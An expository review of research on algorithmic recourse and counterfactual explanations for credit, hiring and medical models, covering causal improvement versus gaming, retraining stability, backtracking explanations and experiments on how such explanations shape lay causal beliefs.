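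The group version averages over similar people, as the 2020 search for acceptance did, so it needs only a causal graph without hidden common causes. Vaccination affects the only other feature, symptoms, so all visitors count as similar and each gets 91%. This number is arguably more useful, because vaccination doesn't cure an existing infection, and by a later visit people will have had new chances to catch or avoid Covid.

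Improvement is of little use to a visitor if the model doesn't notice it. König and colleagues therefore prove a guarantee for models whose average score after the action equals the chance of improvement, which I will write as $p$. Let $\eta$ be the chance of acceptance and $t$ the score needed for it. Accepted people score at most 1 and rejected people at most $t$, so

$$p\;\le\;\eta\cdot 1+(1-\eta)\,t\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \eta\;\ge\;\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

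With a 95% chance of improvement and a threshold of 0.5, the chance of acceptance is at least 90%. For vaccination in the group version, the guaranteed minimum is 82%, and the actual chance in the example is about 87%.

An accurate ordinary model meets the condition for the group version if there are no hidden common causes and the new profiles resemble ones in the training data. The individual version needs a model that also uses the person's old record and the action they took. Without the old record, a lender may be unable to tell that someone has improved.

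The 2021 proposal required advice to produce both improvement and acceptance. The later one drops acceptance as a separate requirement, because requiring it would rule out real ways to improve that the current model can't detect.

### What improvement costs

They tested the method on four simulated datasets with known equations. The table compares the individual version of ICR with a causal search for acceptance, both with a target of 95%. The column for similar models gives the share accepted by other models fitted to the same data with about the same accuracy.

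| Data | Goal | Improved | Accepted | Accepted by similar models | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, all causes | Acceptance | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.4 |
| | Improvement | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.1 |
| Three features, one an effect | Acceptance | 23% | 100% | 73% | 2.2 |
| | Improvement | 96% | 98% | 98% | 3.3 |
| Programming skill | Acceptance | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.1 |
| | Improvement | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.2 |
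| Covid | Acceptance | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.5 |
| | Improvement | 95% | 95% | 95% | 2.0 |

In the programming data, the search for acceptance recommended only changes to people's profiles on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. ICR recommended a degree or more work experience, at about a hundred times the cost. The researchers set those costs themselves rather than measuring them, but a degree does take more effort than extra activity on a website. Across all the tests, the 2023 conference version of *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* gives an average cost of 1.3 for the individual search for acceptance and 4.3 for individual ICR.

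The most surprising result comes from the first dataset, where only 49% of the people who sought acceptance improved, even though all the features cause the outcome and so nobody can game the model. The easiest action that gains acceptance takes a person just over the threshold of 0.5, where about half of people have a good outcome.

König and colleagues conclude that similar models are unlikely to accept people who follow advice aimed at acceptance. This conclusion is too strong, because such models accepted about two thirds to three quarters of these people in three of the datasets and nearly all of them in the Covid data.

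### When the lender refits the model

Refitting the model on new data is the bigger threat to gaming. If the hospital uses equal numbers of records from before and after people took cough drops, the weight on being free of symptoms falls from 5.1 to 3.3. The new model turns away everyone who is unvaccinated, so cough drops now work only for the vaccinated, who made up about 13% of the people originally refused.

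König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, study when advice remains valid after the changes it causes. They call advice performatively valid if the refitted model still accepts every profile that the old one accepted. Their main example is a company that screens applicants for programming jobs with a model that might favour master's degrees and GitHub activity. Earning the degree teaches applicants something. But software can generate GitHub activity, and once enough applicants use it, the activity no longer indicates skill and a refitted model may ignore it.

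They prove that advice stays valid if, among people with the same new features, knowing who acted on advice doesn't help to predict the outcome. Without hidden common causes, this condition can fail for two reasons. The action may change an effect of the outcome, as adding GitHub activity does. Or an effect of the outcome may have determined who got the advice, which can invalidate even advice to get a degree.

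In their example of the second problem, whether someone qualifies depends on having a degree and on autonomy, an unrecorded trait spread evenly from 0 to 1. People with a degree qualify if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one need more than 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without one, only those who qualify are active. The model accepts everyone with a degree, since 55% of them qualify, and rejects only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity.

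The rejected applicants all have an autonomy of at most 0.55. If they get degrees, only those above 0.45 qualify, which is 0.10/0.55, or 18%. Suppose that, among the people with a degree and GitHub activity in the new data, a fifth are these applicants and the rest come from the original population. The share of qualified people in this group is then

$$0.2\times0.18+0.8\times0.55\approx0.476$$

This is below 0.5, so the refitted model rejects everyone with that profile, including people who had a degree all along. (The paper gives 0.484, which leads to the same decision.)

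The example shows that acting on causes isn't always safe, but it depends on weak advice. The individual version of ICR would estimate these applicants' chance of improvement at 18% and wouldn't recommend the degree at any sensible target. The group version would estimate it at 55%, because it ignores what the missing GitHub activity suggests about their autonomy.

König and colleagues also give two conditions under which acting only on causes is safe. The first is that the relevant background variables take new, independent values after the action, so the old record contains no extra information. The second is that these variables stay the same and the old and new records contain the same information about them. Linear equations with additive background variables meet the second condition.

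They then simulated five kinds of equations and a college admissions case fitted to real grades. A third of the data for each refitted model came from people who had followed the advice. For advice aimed at acceptance, the share of these people whom the model accepted fell by 79 to 98 percentage points in five of the six settings and by 1 to 16 points in the sixth. For ICR, it didn't fall in any of them. But the researchers had deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the tests measure how much damage gaming does when it is the easy option and don't measure how often it is.

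### Retraining until nothing changes

A lender refits its model repeatedly. Each new model changes the advice, which changes the next applicants' features. Avasarala and colleagues look for a stable point, where the lender retrains on the data its model produced and gets the same model back.

Suppose the number of cards starts out as an exact measure of a hidden trait, reliability, and the true outcome is savings plus reliability. Savings and reliability are unrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Weights of 1 on savings and 1 on cards then predict the outcome perfectly, even though opening a card doesn't change it. If everyone then saves one more unit and opens one more card, each person's score rises by 2, but the true outcome rises by only 1, so every score is one point too high.

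If the lender's formula has a constant term, retraining subtracts one point from everyone's score and leaves both weights at 1. Applicants' best response doesn't change, so this is already a stable point. They still have to open dummy cards, because anyone who doesn't falls a point behind the others.

The formula in the 2026 model has no constant term, so retraining has to correct the scores through the weights. With ordinary least squares, both weights fall to 0.67, rise to 0.76, drop to 0.73, and settle at about 0.74. At that stable point, the score rises by 1.09 and the true outcome by 0.74. People respond less strongly to the smaller weights, so there is less gaming than at the start, but a dummy card still adds as much to the score as a unit of savings.

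Stability therefore doesn't end gaming. The best response $a^*$ doesn't depend on the applicant's own features $x$, so everyone gets the same advice and opens the same number of cards, and the people with the most cards are still the most reliable. In the hospital, by contrast, symptoms became a worse guide to infection because only the people who had been turned away took cough drops.

Retraining may also fail to settle. Avasarala and colleagues prove that it does if the costs are quadratic, the loss function is suitably curved and smooth, the data have few extreme values, and

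$$\kappa<\frac{m}{\beta\Lambda},\qquad \Lambda=\lVert C^{-1}\rVert\bigl(\lVert G_x\rVert^2+\lVert G_x\rVert\,\lVert G_y\rVert\bigr)$$

Here $m$ is the minimum curvature of the loss and $\beta$ limits how fast its slope can change. The condition is harder to meet when actions take little effort or when their effects spread widely through the graph. In the card example, $\Lambda=2$ and $m$ can't be larger than $\beta$, so $\kappa$ would have to be below one half to meet the condition. The example settles even though $\kappa=2$, so the condition, though sufficient, is not necessary.

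### The tests on credit data

They ran the method on two datasets. One consists of loan applicants simulated with equations that Karimi and co-authors used in 2020, and the other contains records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, reduced to six features.

Full retraining settled quickly on the loan data when $\kappa$ was small but did not settle when $\kappa$ was 5, 10 or 15, while on the Taiwanese data it settled within a few rounds at every value tested. A slower method, which adjusts the weights slightly each round, made steady progress on both datasets. The proof covers only values of $\kappa$ below about $10^{-8}$ on either dataset. For given weights, the size of people's actions is proportional to $\kappa$, so the guarantee applies only when people hardly react to the model.

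Stable models also predicted outcomes better than a model trained without accounting for people's reactions, and the advantage grew with $\kappa$. They were close to the best models found by a long random search. In one version of the test, nobody could change their savings directly, but savings still changed a lot because people changed features further up the graph.

These results are useful evidence about prediction and convergence, but weaker evidence that the method reduces gaming. In the loan data, every feature that people can act on affects the outcome, so there is nothing like a dummy card. In the Taiwanese data, the outcome is the output of a logistic regression on the same six features rather than observed repayment, so changing any feature with a nonzero weight counts as changing the "true" outcome.

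The method treats higher outcome values as better, but as printed, the loan outcome generally falls as income and savings rise, and the Taiwanese outcome is the predicted probability of default. These definitions may be misprints, but they make it hard to read the recommended actions as financial advice.

### When acceptance is enough

An applicant may reasonably want only the loan. Getting accepted usually takes less effort than improving, and some people who are refused don't need to improve. About 5% of the visitors whom the hospital turned away were free of Covid, and for them, taking cough drops corrected the model's mistake. Opening dummy accounts would do the same for a creditworthy applicant with too few cards. König and colleagues accept that gaming a model isn't always bad and may be justified when the model does something morally questionable.

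They also separate advice from the grounds for contesting a decision. Someone refused entry to an event because the model associates their country of origin with Covid should be able to find that out, even though they can't change where they come from. The 2021 paper suggests giving people such explanations on request and guaranteeing only the advice that leads to improvement.

The lender has good reason not to promise acceptance without requiring improvement, because honouring advice about dummy cards would commit it to approving people it has no reason to think can repay. It could stop using the number of cards, but features that people can game are often good predictors, so the model might become less accurate. Even applicants who improve may be rejected when places are limited because, as König and colleagues point out, the threshold may rise if many applicants improve.

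Aiming for improvement also takes more causal knowledge. A search for acceptance can get each feature's effect on the decision from the lender's own model, while ICR requires knowledge of what causes repayment. Lenders see repayment only for people they lent to, and in hiring it isn't clear what "qualified" means. The 2026 guarantees also assume a linear score and a known causal graph with linear effects. If the graph wrongly includes an arrow from number of cards to repayment, ICR will count opening a dummy account as improvement.

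## Asking why a loan was refused: explanations that change earlier causes

Some applicants want an explanation rather than advice. They want to know what would have had to be different for the lender to approve them, whether or not they can change it now. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give "Why was my loan application rejected?" as an example of a question that calls for an explanation, and treat planning as a separate use of counterfactuals.

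The two uses can need different counterfactuals. *Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) gives the example of a factory where one stop signal halts two production lines. The signal is on and both lines have stopped. If someone had intervened on line A alone to keep it running, the signal would still have been on, so line B would still have stopped. But if the equipment was working as usual, line A could only have kept running because the signal was off, and then line B would have kept running too.

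The first answer is a structural counterfactual, which holds the background variables fixed. The second is a backtracking counterfactual, which keeps every equation and changes the background variables instead. Philosophers have long faced the same choice. If everything follows from the laws of nature and the starting conditions, then events could have gone differently only if the laws or the starting conditions had been different. David Lewis changed the laws by imagining a "small miracle" just before the event, and Pearl's interventions are a precise version of this.

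Interventions suit advice because someone who follows advice acts on their current situation. Depositing \$5,000 doesn't change the career that led to their salary. A backtracking counterfactual may suit an explanation better, because it describes how the ordinary causes could have produced an applicant the lender would approve. Von Kügelgen and colleagues accept that recourse needs interventions, and propose backtracking for people who want to understand, diagnose or contest a decision. They also cite experiments in which people backtracked more often when asked about the causes of an imagined event than when asked about its effects.

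### The \$75,000 applicant again

The applicant from the savings example earns \$75,000 and has \$25,000 in the bank, which is \$2,500 more than 30% of their salary. They have 200,000 of the 225,000 points they need for approval.

Suppose their balance had been \$30,000. Under an intervention, their salary would still be \$75,000. Under backtracking, the extra \$5,000 needs a cause, which could be a higher salary, a larger background variable for the balance, or any mixture of the two. To choose between these, we need a measure of how close each alternative is to the real situation. One option that von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest is to divide squared changes by variances:

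$$d(u^{*},u)=\frac12\left[\frac{(u_1^{*}-u_1)^2}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{(u_2^{*}-u_2)^2}{\sigma_2^2}\right]$$

Here $u_1$, the background variable for salary, equals the salary itself, and $u_2$ is the background variable for the balance. The plausibility of an alternative is proportional to $e^{-d}$, so it falls as $d$ grows. Suppose the standard deviations are about \$31,600 for $u_1$ and \$2,500 for $u_2$, so salaries vary widely but people with the same salary have similar balances. The most plausible explanation for a \$30,000 balance is then a salary about \$15,600 higher and $u_2$ only about \$325 higher.

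The applicant's actual question was about approval. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the changes in the two background variables. As before, an extra dollar of salary is worth 2.5 points and an extra dollar in the bank is worth 5, so approval requires

$$2.5\,\delta_1+5\,\delta_2=25{,}000$$

The distance is smallest when each change is proportional to its points per dollar times its variance:

$$\frac{\delta_1}{\delta_2}=\frac{2.5\,\sigma_1^2}{5\,\sigma_2^2}\approx 80,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta_1\approx 9{,}760,\quad \delta_2\approx 120$$

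The balance rises by 0.3 × 9,760 + 120, or about \$3,050. The most plausible approved version of this applicant therefore earns about \$84,760 and has about \$28,050 in the bank. The lender could say, "You would most likely have been approved if you had earned about \$9,760 more, and you would then also have saved about \$3,050 more."

### Why this explanation isn't advice

The applicant could reach that profile by getting the raise and adding \$120 to their savings, but the explanation is not necessarily a good recommendation. The distance depends on how much people vary, so it is no better a guide to effort than the range-based cost was. A \$5,000 deposit changes $u_2$ by two standard deviations, which makes its distance 40 times that of a \$10,000 raise. An applicant with a relative willing to give them the money might still find the deposit much easier.

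The explanation may also be right even when the advice would fail. Suppose seniority determines people's salary and, separately, how much they save, while salary has no effect on savings. If every level of seniority still goes with the same salary and balance as before, the backtracking explanation doesn't change. But now a raise without more seniority adds nothing to savings. An applicant who gets the \$9,760 raise and deposits \$120 has about 210,000 points, and the lender refuses again.

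Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that any two causal models that turn the same background variables into the same features give the same backtracking counterfactuals, even if their arrows differ. A diagnosis is therefore easier to obtain than advice, because a diagnosis needs less causal knowledge. The result also means that a correct diagnosis can't show which feature to change.

Some questions have no backtracking answer. If everyone's balance were exactly 30% of their salary, no background conditions could produce a salary of \$75,000 with a balance of \$30,000, although an intervention could.

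### Limiting what may vary

Unrestricted backtracking lets every background variable change, including ones that have nothing to do with the question. De Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, show this with an example from von Kügelgen and colleagues:

$$X:=U_X,\qquad Y:=X+U_Y,\qquad Z:=X+Y+U_Z$$

The observed values of $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are 1, 2 and 2, so the background variables $U_X$, $U_Y$ and $U_Z$ are 1, 1 and −1. What would $X$ and $Z$ have been if $Y$ had been 3? If only $U_Y$ may change, $X$ stays at 1 and $Z$ is 3, as under an intervention. If only $U_X$ may change, $X$ is 2 and $Z$ is 4. Changing $U_Z$ does not affect $Y$, but unrestricted backtracking still lets $U_Z$ vary, which makes the answer for $Z$ more uncertain.

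This matters less if the explanation gives only the most plausible alternative. Changing $U_Z$ would add distance without affecting the decision, so the closest solution leaves it unchanged. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) looks for small changes in the background, so it also leaves $U_Z$ unchanged. The more serious problem is ruling out unwanted changes that would affect the decision. For example, an unrestricted explanation might be that an applicant would have been approved if they had been older.

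De Aguas and Jullum therefore have the modeller make two separate choices. The scope is the set of background variables that may change, while the others keep their actual values. The kernel specifies how plausible each change within the scope is. In the savings example, a scope containing only salary's background gives a salary of \$85,000 and a balance of \$28,000, while one containing only the balance's background gives a salary of \$75,000 and a balance of \$30,000. If the scope is too narrow, there may be no answer, as when only $U_Z$ may change. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) similarly shows that fixing more variables gradually moves from allowing backtracking to forbidding it.

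They tried this on the Adult census data, with a model that predicts high or low income from education, type of employer, weekly hours and occupation. For each of 200 people predicted to have a low income, they generated 1,000 alternative backgrounds. A number $\rho$ sets how similar the alternatives are to the person's real background. At $\rho=0$ the variables in the scope are drawn afresh, and when $\rho$ is near 1 they hardly change. The last three columns describe the alternatives that got a high prediction at $\rho=0$.

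| Background that may change | High prediction, $\rho=0$ | High prediction, $\rho=0.9$ | More education | Longer hours | Different occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education only | 7.6% | 3.2% | 99.6% | 76.6% | 63.3% |
| All four model features | 8.2% | 4.1% | 91.6% | 77.2% | 86.5% |
| Everything, including age and sex | 8.9% | 5.1% | 91.5% | 79.7% | 87.7% |

In the first row, only the background of education could change, yet most of the successful alternatives also had longer hours and a different occupation, because education affects both in the graph. Fixing a feature's background therefore doesn't fix the feature itself, so a modeller who wants age to stay the same has to fix every background variable that affects it.

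The percentages themselves deserve less weight. At $\rho=0$, the changed variables are unrelated to the person's real ones, so the explanations don't stay close to the facts. At $\rho=0.9$, the education-only scope produced no successes for more than half of the people. The column for hours counts any increase, however small. De Aguas and Jullum took the graph from earlier work as a benchmark, and they draw no conclusions about real incomes.

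They also work out when someone can restate a diagnosis as a rule for changing features directly. All the relevant effects must pass through those features, and the value the diagnosis selects must not reveal anything more about how the person would respond to it. The census model meets both conditions because its prediction depends only on the four features. However, the rule would count as recourse only if people could also change all four together.

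### An intervention as one of many histories

*A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee, 2025) proves that when each profile corresponds to exactly one set of background values, one of the possible backtracking answers is always the same as the interventional answer. Solving the unchanged equations for the profile after the intervention gives the matching background values. After a \$5,000 deposit, for example, an applicant has a salary of \$75,000 and a balance of \$30,000. The original equations give the same profile if the applicant's background value for the balance is \$7,500.

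The theorem guarantees that this history is possible, but it may be far from the most plausible one. The guarantee can also fail when a profile can correspond to several backgrounds. Liu and colleagues simulated three such systems and checked whether the original equations could have produced the result of an intervention. The equations always could in one system, could with a probability of 88% in another, and never could in the third.

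Fatemi and colleagues use the overlap to build a method called BRACE, which minimises

$$d_X(x,x^{*})+\lambda\,d_U(u,u^{*})$$

The first term keeps the features close to the person's own, and the second does the same for the background variables. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the ordinary search from 2017, and a very large $\lambda$ gives a pure backtracking search. One example is a 24-year-old woman in the German credit data with a loan of \$4,308 over 48 months, whom the model classified as high-risk.

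| Method | Age | Loan | Months | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual application | 24 | \$4,308 | 48 | \$90 |
| Ordinary or causal search | 24 | \$4,308 | 32.8 | \$131 |
| BRACE, $\lambda=1$ | 24 | \$4,087 | 33.0 | \$124 |
| BRACE, $\lambda=1.2$ | 24 | \$3,736 | 33.3 | \$112 |
| Pure backtracking | 27.2 | \$2,727 | 35.7 | \$76 |

Fatemi and colleagues argue that BRACE gives more actionable results because the monthly payment stays closer to the original \$90. They don't calculate the payment for pure backtracking, which is even closer. But pure backtracking would require the applicant to be three years older and borrow \$1,581 less. The comparison with the causal search is also a little unfair because that search could change the repayment period directly. Karimi and colleagues had ruled out such changes in their own test on these data.

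### Closeness is a choice

The table also shows how much depends on the measure of closeness. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.2 reduces the suggested loan by \$351, and nothing in the credit records favours either value. The savings example is just as sensitive:

| Measure of closeness for the background variables | Salary | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, divided by variances | \$84,760 | \$28,050 |
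| Absolute changes, divided by standard deviations | \$85,000 | \$28,000 |
| Squared changes in raw dollars | \$77,000 | \$29,600 |

All three profiles have 225,000 points and satisfy the same equations. The first two suggest that the lender refused because of the applicant's salary, while the third suggests that it was mostly because of their savings. Dividing by variances seems more sensible to me than using raw dollars, since an unusual balance is then harder to explain away. But that is a judgement about what makes a good explanation, and more data on salaries and balances wouldn't settle it.

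Data on real people describe only the actual world. They can show how common each background is, but not which alternative background belongs with which person. De Aguas and Jullum measured the resulting uncertainty for people whose prediction changes from low to high, asking how often the successful alternative includes at least a bachelor's degree. With only the separate distributions of actual and alternative profiles, the answer could be anything from 0% to 100% in 16 of 18 versions of the test. Adding the share of people whose prediction changes narrowed the typical range to about 12 percentage points, but ordinary data don't usually reveal that share either.

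Sometimes the person's background is itself uncertain. If the bank records only that the applicant's balance is between \$20,000 and \$30,000, their background variable could be anything from −\$2,500 to \$7,500. Liu and colleagues start from the probability distribution over the backgrounds that fit the record and use optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the smallest average distance moved. Without further restrictions, this amounts to moving each possible background to the nearest one that gives the desired result. With the variance-based distance, the explanation would raise the salary by between zero and about \$19,500, depending on the applicant's actual balance.

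A second version of their method requires the new background variables to be independent of each other, as they usually are in the original causal model. This can change the answer. In one of their examples, the unrestricted version gives two outcomes with equal probability, while the restricted version gives only one.

Liu and colleagues designed the method partly to avoid choosing a kernel in advance. They had found that changing the scale of a common kernel reduced the average distance between actual and alternative backgrounds from 2.57 to 0.15 in one example and from 2.21 to 0.07 in another. They acknowledge that preferring the smallest total movement is also a modelling choice. The method assumes that the causal graph, the equations and the distribution of the background variables are known, and they tested it only on simulated systems.

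### When plausibility hides what the model does

Backtracking explanations stay within what the causal equations can produce and favour likely cases, which is a disadvantage for anyone trying to find out how a model behaves. The lender in the savings example would approve someone with no salary and \$45,000 in the bank, since 5 × 45,000 = 225,000. The equation predicts a balance of zero for that person, so their background variable would be 17 standard deviations away from the applicant's. An auditor would want to know about this profile, but a search for plausible explanations would never find it.

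Even a causally impossible input can show what a model responds to, as changing the law students' race did. If lowering only an applicant's age by ten years changes the model's decision, the model responds to age, whether or not such an applicant could exist.

Altmeyer (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, calls "plausibility at all costs" a misguided aim and warns that focusing narrowly on it can lead people to trust untrustworthy systems. The alternative is to put faithfulness first. A counterfactual is faithful if it is consistent with what the model has learned about the inputs, and plausible if it is consistent with the real data. A method that searches only among realistic profiles can produce sensible explanations for a model that would also change its decision in response to nonsensical inputs.

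This is a strong argument against using plausible explanations as evidence that a model is sound, but a much weaker argument about advice. An audit only has to be right about the model's output for a given input, while advice also has to be feasible and causally consistent. A backtracking diagnosis has to be causally consistent but need not be feasible, since it can mention a different upbringing or an earlier start to a career. Altmeyer also recognises that recourse needs causal knowledge, because methods without it can recommend gaming the model.

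A lender could therefore use unrestricted searches for its audits and causal ones for its letters to applicants. If the two give very different results, the lender has reason to examine the model and perhaps retrain it.

In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the conflict by changing the model. Their method repeatedly generates counterfactuals during training and penalises the model for scoring these artificial profiles above real members of the target class. It also takes counterfactuals from early in the search, when they have barely changed, and trains the model to classify them like the original person. If a feature such as age can't change, the penalty ignores differences in that feature, which should teach the model to rely on the others.

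They compared this with ordinary training on nine datasets. Faithful counterfactuals came closer to real examples on seven of them, by about 10% on the housing data and on both credit datasets. The Adult data showed no clear change by this measure but did by another. When a feature was off limits, the changes needed for a different decision shrank by 66% on the Give Me Some Credit data but grew by 18% on the credit card default data. The protection itself didn't always work. On Give Me Some Credit, the model was more sensitive to age after counterfactual training (0.71) than after ordinary training (0.16).

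These results suggest that training can make a model's own counterfactuals more realistic, at least on some data, but the training doesn't make them causally consistent. Altmeyer and colleagues apply their constraints to one feature at a time and acknowledge that this ignores links such as the one between age and education.

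## The office plant and the salary: how explanations change beliefs about causes

A counterfactual explanation can correctly describe a model and still give the reader a wrong idea of how the world works. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested this in two experiments with 364 people. They asked participants to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Some participants learned that an AI system predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom, and that it would have predicted at least £30,000 if he had owned an office plant.

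This counterfactual mostly meets the usual standards. It is valid, Tom can easily buy a plant, plenty of well-paid people own one, and a plant has no obvious effect on his other features. But buying one would change only the prediction, which gains Tom nothing because the AI doesn't set his pay. An applicant who games a lender's model, by contrast, at least gets the loan.

### Nine features and three questions

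The first experiment had 93 participants, all native English speakers living in the UK or Ireland. Tešić and Hahn assigned them at random to three groups:

- The control group (30 people) heard nothing about an AI.
- The prediction group (31 people) learned which features the AI used and that it predicted a low salary for Tom.
- The explanation group (32 people) also received a counterfactual explanation for each feature.

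The researchers made up nine features. Education and working in the public or private sector plausibly affect salary. An office plant and a smart watch seem irrelevant. Expensive clothes, expensive haircuts and a rented penthouse are more likely to be effects of a high salary than causes. The other two were hours of sleep and going skiing several times a year.

For each feature, participants answered three questions on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated the extent to which they would expect employees with that feature to earn more (expectation), how confident they were in that answer, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire the feature in the hope of a higher salary (action). In some of the action questions, participants had to assume that Tom had the time and money, so that these constraints wouldn't affect their answers. The expectation question measures prediction, while the action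 question is a proxy for beliefs about causes. Both are necessary because a feature such as renting a penthouse can predict a high salary without being a good way to get one.

The table gives the p-values, which are the chances of seeing differences at least this large if the groups didn't really differ.

| Comparison | Expectation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction vs control | .03 | .74 |
| Explanation vs prediction | .36 | below .001 |
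| Explanation vs control | .002 | below .001 |

Hearing about the AI's prediction raised people's expectations that the features go with higher pay, and the explanations didn't reliably raise them further. But only the explanations made people reliably more willing to recommend action. So people didn't become more willing to recommend office plants just because they thought plants were better predictors of salary.

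The groups didn't differ reliably in their action ratings for education and sector. People already recommended those without help from an AI, so the ratings had little room to rise. The effect came from the other seven features, where acting on the explanation made less sense.

Tešić and Hahn call this change in belief unjustified, which is mostly right but a little strong. If a plant is enough to change an accurate model's prediction, then plants probably go with higher pay, and one possible reason is that they help. That argument should have raised expectations as well, though, and there is no clear sign that it did. (With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small rise.)

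The action question may also measure something besides causal belief. Participants read in the instructions that they had found the AI while looking for ways to help Tom. They could reasonably have assumed that its explanations were relevant to that task, and recommended the plant without any real view about how plants affect pay.

### Why "if only" sounds like "because"

Someone who says "if only I had left earlier" usually means that leaving late caused the problem. Psychologists have found that imagining an alternative can also change what people believe about causes, because they compare what happened with an alternative when they judge causes. Tešić and Hahn describe an experiment by Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne about a runner with a sprained ankle who takes a painkiller that causes fatigue and loses her race. People who know of another painkiller without that side effect judge that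 the one she took caused the loss. If the other painkiller would also have tired her, people blame the first one less.

A counterfactual sentence states such an alternative explicitly. According to *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023), people who read or think "I would have got high marks if I had had extra time" become more inclined to judge that the lack of time caused their marks. Byrne proposes that people given a counterfactual think of both the facts and the alternative from the start, while people given a sentence with "because" initially think only of the facts. Eye-tracking experiments support this account, since people look at pictures of both possibilities when they hear a counterfactual but at a picture of only one when they hear a causal statement.

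In Tom's case, the two possibilities are that he has no plant and a low predicted salary, or that he has a plant and a higher predicted salary. They look like the results of an experiment in which someone changed only the plant, which is a fair description of what happened to the model's input. A reader who forgets that these salaries are predictions will mistake the comparison for a claim about Tom's actual pay.

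Even in everyday thinking, the counterfactuals people imagine don't always match the causes they name. After a car crash, people tend to name a drunk driver as the cause, but when they imagine how the victim could have avoided it, they often think of a different route home. The route made a difference to that crash, but it doesn't explain why crashes happen in general. *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Byrne, 2019) therefore warned that some counterfactuals help people understand a system more than others.

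Explanations may change causal beliefs even without an "if". *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* reports an experiment in a large online course on data analysis. Students read about a correlation between smoking and cancer, and the share who interpreted the analysis as causal was 15.2 percentage points higher when the description included an explanation. A second course gave a similar result. Researchers make the same mistake with explanations that score each feature's contribution to a prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists causal misreadings of such scores in published papers, including the claim that a feature matters more for the underlying phenomenon because it has a higher score.

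Tešić and Hahn's experiment shows that adding counterfactual explanations changed people's recommendations. No group received another kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations with "because" would have done the same.

### A warning about correlation

In the second experiment, 271 new participants answered the same questions, and about half of each group also read a warning. The explanation group's warning said that AI systems learn correlations, that a correlated feature doesn't necessarily cause a higher salary, and that the explanations describe those correlations too. Participants saw the warning on its own page and again before the questions.

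Without the warning, the explanations again raised action ratings above the prediction group's (p = .02) but didn't reliably change expectations. With the warning, the explanation group's action ratings fell (p = .01) to about the prediction group's level.

People who received explanations together with the warning still recommended action more than either control group did. This time the prediction alone had also raised action ratings (p < .001), and the warning didn't reliably lower them in the prediction group (p = .39). The warning therefore removed roughly the increase due to the explanations, but not the increase due to the prediction.

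The warning's effect was also indiscriminate, with lower ratings for almost all the features in the explanation group. A good correction would lower ratings for the office plant but not for a useful degree. To do that, the warning would have to identify which features affect pay, and a model that has learned only correlations can't supply that information.

These results don't all deserve the same confidence. Tešić and Hahn report an effect size of $\eta^2=.03$ for the first experiment, which means that the groups accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings. They considered this small and recruited more people for the second experiment because of it. For the kind of test they used, the usual formula is

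$$\eta^2=\frac{H-k+1}{n-k}$$

where $H$ is the test statistic (27 for the action ratings), $k$ is the number of groups and $n$ is the number of observations. With the 93 participants as $n$, this gives .28, which would be a large effect. It gives .03 if $n$ is 837, the total number of ratings at nine per person.

So the tests seem to treat nine ratings from one person as if they came from nine people. Some people recommend things more readily than others, so one person's ratings tend to be similar, and ignoring this makes the p-values too small. Even if ratings from the same person had a correlation of only 0.1, a p-value of .01 would rise to about .05. The researchers had first fitted models that allow for differences between people, but dropped them because the ratings were too skewed. The effect of the explanations in the first experiment would probably remain significant after correcting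 for this, and it appeared again in the second. The evidence that the warning had an effect is weaker. The paper gives no separate effect size for it, and by the same formula all the differences among the six groups in the second experiment account for only about 2.6% of the variation in action ratings.

A more recent study, *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), supports the general idea of telling people what an explanation leaves out. The researchers interviewed nine people, who often filled gaps in an explanation with their own assumptions without noticing. Giving them further explanations didn't reliably correct this. The researchers then built a chatbot that points out when a conclusion goes beyond the explanation and offers another explanation that answers the question. In a test with 316 people, it helped participants recognise unsupported conclusions. However,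 the test didn't include counterfactual explanations, and an interactive correction is more demanding than a printed note.

*Causality in Explainable AI*, a CHAI blog post about medical AI, argues that healthcare practitioners are used to subtle distinctions and can judge for themselves how useful explanations are once they understand that the explanations describe the model and not the world. That is plausible, but the misreadings in published papers suggest that expertise alone isn't enough.

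### Preferred, trusted and accurate

People can also like an explanation without learning much from it. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) tested this in *Features of Explainability* with an imaginary app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five features: units of alcohol, drinking time, body weight, gender, and whether the person's stomach was full or empty.

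In the first 40 cases, each of the 127 participants guessed the app's decision and then saw the answer. One group also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another group saw a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". The control group saw only the decision. Everyone then guessed in 40 more cases without feedback or explanations. The last two columns below show total questionnaire scores.

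| Group | Correct guesses | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Decision only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

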